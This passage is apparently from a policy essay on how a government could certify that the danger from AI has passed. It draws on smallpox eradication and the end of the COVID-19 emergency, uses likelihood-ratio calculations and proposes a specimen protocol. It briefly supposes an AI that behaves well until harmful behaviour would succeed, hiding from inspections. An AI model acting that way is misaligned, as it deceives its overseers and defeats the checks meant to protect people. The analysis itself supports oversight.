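Here L is 4 × 5 × 2, or 40. If f is 5%, the combined factor for the three results is only 13.6. The total falls from 132 to 45, and the expected rate rises to 0.023%, more than twice the limit.

The formula never gives more than 1/f, which is 20, however large L becomes. With the quiet years and the inspections, the total would be at most 66. The adviser would do better to improve the inspections, which don't depend on how AI systems behave. If better inspections had a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 3, the total would be 119, enough for a declaration.

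To pool evidence, the adviser should group it by shared assumption, estimate how likely each assumption is to fail in a dangerous world, apply the formula within each group, and multiply the results. The hard part is noticing the assumptions, and critics who want the declaration to fail are probably better at this than people who have worked towards it.

### How smallpox ended

Smallpox is the best-documented case of an international body declaring a global danger over. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted that the disease was gone.

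WHO chose its criterion for smallpox eradication in advance. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of a history of the campaign, a 1962 definition required three years without a case after a satisfactory vaccination programme. From 1967, WHO's experts instead asked whether the virus had stopped spreading, and required at least two years without a case in a country with active surveillance. The chapter describes the two-year period as arbitrary but supported by experience. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, so two years was about three times the longest delay.

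Two years could be enough because people were actively searching for cases. Suppose the searchers had a 90% chance each year of finding smallpox if it was still spreading. Two years without a case would then be 100 times as likely if the disease was gone as if it was still spreading. That is a likelihood ratio of 100, compared with 1.02 for two quiet years in the AI calculation.

WHO also checked the searchers' work. Assessment teams revisited up to a tenth of the searched places each month. In some countries, survey teams checked children for the facial scars that smallpox leaves. Some older children should have had scars from the years when the disease was still common, so a team that found none had probably not looked properly. WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case, and nobody collected it. Searchers asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward, partly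 to find out whether earlier teams had visited.

WHO had a stake in the result, so it asked outside experts to judge each country's claim. A Brazilian health official chaired the first commission, for South America, which examined the records rather superficially. So WHO, with few exceptions, kept a country's own officials off later commissions. It also sought members from neighbouring countries, which would suffer most from a mistake. Two members of the Indonesian commission arrived doubting that smallpox was gone, and WHO welcomed their doubts because the world would be more likely to believe them if they changed their minds. Each commission had to say either that it was satisfied or what further work would satisfy it. WHO's *Smallpox* describes the Global Commission, which made the final judgment, as an independent panel of scientists from 19 nations.

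The declaration let countries stop vaccinating, but WHO prepared for the possibility that it was wrong. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, WHO kept enough vaccine for at least 200 million people and had 131 rumours of new cases investigated between 1980 and 1986, all of which proved false. To prevent a false alarm from restarting mass vaccination, WHO advised countries to vaccinate only after an experienced doctor and a laboratory test had both supported the diagnosis. Governments also reduced the number of laboratories holding the virus from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984. A 1978 outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, had shown that such stocks were dangerous. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) adds that the plan included research to maintain expertise in similar viruses, so that people who understood the danger would still be available.

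AI would be much harder to certify as safe than smallpox was to certify as eradicated. According to the chapter on certification, certifying eradication was possible because smallpox had no animal host, rarely infected people without visible symptoms, and did not lie dormant in the body and return later. An AI system that behaves well until it expects harmful behavior to succeed would resemble a dormant infection, and a search for visible cases would miss it.

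### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency while the virus was still spreading. In January 2023, its emergency committee thought the pandemic was probably at a turning point, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023). Countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. The committee kept the emergency in force at that meeting, discussed what might go wrong if it ended, and asked WHO to plan how to keep attention on the disease afterwards.

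At its next meeting, in May, the committee advised ending the emergency. An emergency had to be an extraordinary event, endanger other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response (WHO, 2023). The committee judged that COVID-19 was no longer unusual or unexpected. Deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, mainly because most people had some immunity, but WHO still rated the global risk as high. The committee warned that this was not the time to "dismantle systems" and noted that WHO could convene an emergency committee again.

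The declaration therefore meant that treating the disease as an emergency was no longer the right way to manage it, not that the danger was low. An adviser on AI has to be clear about which of these claims the government is making. A steady 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would eventually stop being unusual or unexpected, but it would be just as deadly.

Phillips (2023), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic Will Be Over When Americans Think It Is*, proposed that the pandemic would end in the United States when most people accepted the risk of exposure, not when officials declared it over. In a poll he cited, nearly half of respondents said they had already returned to their old lives, while a third expected to wait more than a year or never do so. This might be a reasonable definition for a disease whose risks people can see around them. But public acceptance would be poor evidence that an AI catastrophe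 had become unlikely, because people can get used to a danger that has never struck.

Official end dates can also hide disagreement. *How epidemics end* describes the end of an epidemic as a process in which officials weigh falling disease rates against economic distress and political pressure to return to normal. Critics accused the WHO of declaring Ebola emergencies too slowly and ending them too soon. An AI regulator would face similar pressure, perhaps more, because companies could earn a great deal if controls ended.

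If WHO had been seriously wrong to end the COVID-19 emergency, its weekly counts of deaths would have shown this fairly quickly, although its director-general worried that countries were reporting less. A government that lifted AI controls too early might get no such warning.

### The cost of declaring too early or too late

If the government declares the danger over too late, people bear the cost of unnecessary controls, perhaps through delayed medicines. If it declares too early, it raises the chance of catastrophe. Write K for the lives lost through each extra year of controls, r for the amount by which the yearly rate would rise if the government lifted controls that were still needed, V for the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and q for the chance that the controls are still needed. Lifting them saves lives on average if

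$$K > q\,r\,V$$

Suppose the controls cause 100,000 deaths a year, r is 1% and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The government should lift the controls only if q, the chance that it still needs them, is below 1.25%. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the threshold is 0.125%. If the adviser has only ten quiet years to go on and still puts q at 47.5%, lifting the controls would prevent 100,000 deaths a year but cause an expected 3.8 million, assuming a catastrophe that kills 800 million. A government with a ceiling on risk would make this comparison only for risks below the ceiling.

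Lifting the controls too early is also harder to correct than keeping them too long, because a government can lift them at its next review but may not notice that it lifted them too early until catastrophe strikes. Suppose q is 1%. Lifting the controls would then cause an expected 80,000 deaths a year, and keeping them would cause about 100,000, so lifting them looks worthwhile. But suppose a year's wait would allow an inspection that settles the question, and without it the government would take ten years to notice a mistake. Lifting the controls now would then cause about 800,000 expected deaths over the ten years, compared with about 100,000 from waiting.

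Lifting the controls would again be the better choice if the government could carry out the inspection while they were lifted and restore them within a year if necessary. Being able to reverse the decision quickly can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence, but only if the inspection can reveal the danger in time and the government can restore the controls. The government could not, for example, recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

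### How a declaration can bring the danger back

The adviser's evidence is mostly about a world with controls in force, but the government wants to know what will happen without them. Suppose the adviser has reached 110 to 1 odds that the world is secure with its controls. Suppose also that, if it is secure, there is a 10% chance that it depends on the controls and the rate would return to 1% a year if the government lifted them. The expected rate after the declaration would then be about 0.11%, eleven times the limit.

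Quiet years don't show whether the world is safe without controls or safe only because of them, since the record would look the same while the controls last. Zhao and colleagues' method for assessing new versions of a self-driving car also covers moving a car from one city to another. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident before the tests that the car met its safety goal in the first city. If the assessor sees at most a 10% chance that the second city is at least as safe for the car, then on the most cautious analysis a safe record supports no confidence that the car will meet the required standard there. An adviser who thinks that lifting the controls would probably make the world more dangerous is in the same position.

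AI controls that depend on continual inspection protect people only while the inspections continue. Smallpox posed this problem to a lesser degree. Once the virus had stopped spreading, ending vaccination could not bring it back, although it left people more vulnerable to an escape from a laboratory. Similarly, people did not lose their immunity to COVID-19 when WHO ended the emergency.

A government's declaration that the danger is over can also make people careless about the safeguards that remain. Zhao and colleagues point out that as self-driving cars improve, the drivers who supervise them may pay less attention and trust the car too much to intervene. Inspectors and AI companies could relax in the same way after the declaration.

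The government should therefore lift its controls in steps, starting with those it could restore most easily. At each step, inspectors could repeat the staged attacks and check whether the remaining safeguards still worked. Several successful steps would not guarantee that the next one would succeed. Zhao and colleagues make this point about software updates. Even if updates generally improve a system, one of them can make it much worse, and the trend does not reveal this before the failure happens.

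### Looking at the evidence again and again

A government that is not ready to declare the danger over will usually review the question again later. If the danger persists and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring it over, ten reviews have about a 40% chance of at least one such mistake. Wrongly lifting the controls also matters more than wrongly keeping them, because it may end the reviews that could correct the mistake.

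The two-hypothesis method has some protection against this. In a dangerous world, a correctly calculated likelihood ratio in favour of security has an average value of 1 at every review. It will therefore reach 110 in at most 1 in 110 such worlds, even if the adviser checks it every day for a century. This protection requires the adviser to keep one running total that includes both good and bad readings, and it fails if the estimated likelihood ratios are too favourable to security.

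The larger danger is that people will relax the standard. WHO's committee met fifteen times over the COVID-19 emergency, and by the last meeting WHO's director-general was worried about growing pandemic fatigue. A government tired of controls might lower the required ratio from 110 to 50, leave out a test it expects to fail, or appoint a panel more likely to agree with it. Governments can make this harder by publishing the review dates, the required evidence and the method of calculation in advance, and by requiring a delay before any change to them takes effect.

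### A specimen protocol

The government could put these rules into a protocol like the following one. The numbers are illustrations and would need public debate.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. A separate finding covers permanent disempowerment. |
| Scope | All AI in the world, including models that anyone can download, under the rules that would apply after the declaration. |
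| Tolerable rate | An expected rate of at most 0.01% a year, including the chance that the assessment is wrong. |
| Quiet years | They count only for their calculated likelihood ratio, which is about 1.1 for ten years. |
| Incidents | Searchers find no unexplained serious precursor during the waiting period, and they catch at least 90% of the incidents that testers stage. |
| Forecasts | Several panels give a rate for each decade. Their forecasts set the starting odds and do not count again as evidence. |
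| Risk models | Two teams build separate models, list the assumptions they share, and estimate the chance that each assumption fails. |
| Indicators | The certifier sets thresholds in advance and keeps some of the tests secret. |
| Structure | Inspectors account for the chips and data centres that could train or run dangerous systems, and estimate how soon the danger would return if controls lapsed. |
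| Combined evidence | The odds that the world is secure reach at least 110 to 1, after allowing for shared assumptions and the effect of lifting controls. |
| Certifier | A panel independent of AI companies and of the government that wants the declaration. It includes known doubters and experts from rival countries. |
| Waiting period | Two years, or three times the longest that a serious hidden failure has taken to come to light, whichever is longer. |
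| Grounds for reversal | A serious precursor, a fall in the share of staged incidents caught, a loss of access for inspectors, or AI capabilities beyond those the panel assessed. |
| Reversal | Any of these grounds restores the controls within days, and the panel then investigates. |

The starting odds are the weakest part of this protocol, since panels disagree widely and a government could choose the estimate it likes best. The certifier should therefore do the calculation twice, with the highest and lowest credible starting odds. If only the optimistic odds justify a declaration, the public should know that before the government acts.

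The waiting period is based on less evidence than the two-year wait for smallpox. Health workers had seen how long several hidden outbreaks took to be discovered, so they knew roughly how long to wait. Nobody has comparable records for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and some failures may stay hidden for longer than the longest delay found so far. If the certifier found such a failure, it would have to lengthen the waiting period.

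Some of the grounds for reversing a declaration would probably arise often. If developers release much more capable systems every few months, the newest systems will repeatedly be ones the panel has not assessed. No declaration could last long under those conditions, which seems right, because the evidence would be about systems that were no longer the most dangerous. The government could still relax controls on older systems that inspectors understood well.

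Under this protocol, the adviser who can point to ten quiet years would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. That evidence might exist, but it would have to come from searches, tests and inspections that nobody has yet carried out on a global scale.

### Whether anyone can recognise the end at the time

Perhaps nobody can recognise the end of the dangerous period until long afterwards, because whether the yearly risk stays low depends on inventions, wars and political choices that have not happened yet. A government has to decide whether the period is over before it knows how those events will turn out.

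This is right about existential security in Ord's sense, which no panel could certify because it is a claim about the entire future. But a government can decide whether to lift particular controls without knowing when the dangerous period ends. It needs a bound on the risk until the next review, and good reasons for believing that bound. If the expected rate is at most 0.01% a year and the next review is in five years, the government accepts a risk of at most about 0.05%. It can defend lifting the controls even if the danger later returns, provided it has kept the means to respond.

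Critics may object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned of disaster before its 1986 launch. The paper argues that people have to use such rough evidence whenever they can't avoid a choice.

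Even a hundred years without a catastrophe would not settle the question. An adviser who began at even odds between a dangerous world and a safe one would still see a 27% chance that the world had been dangerous throughout.
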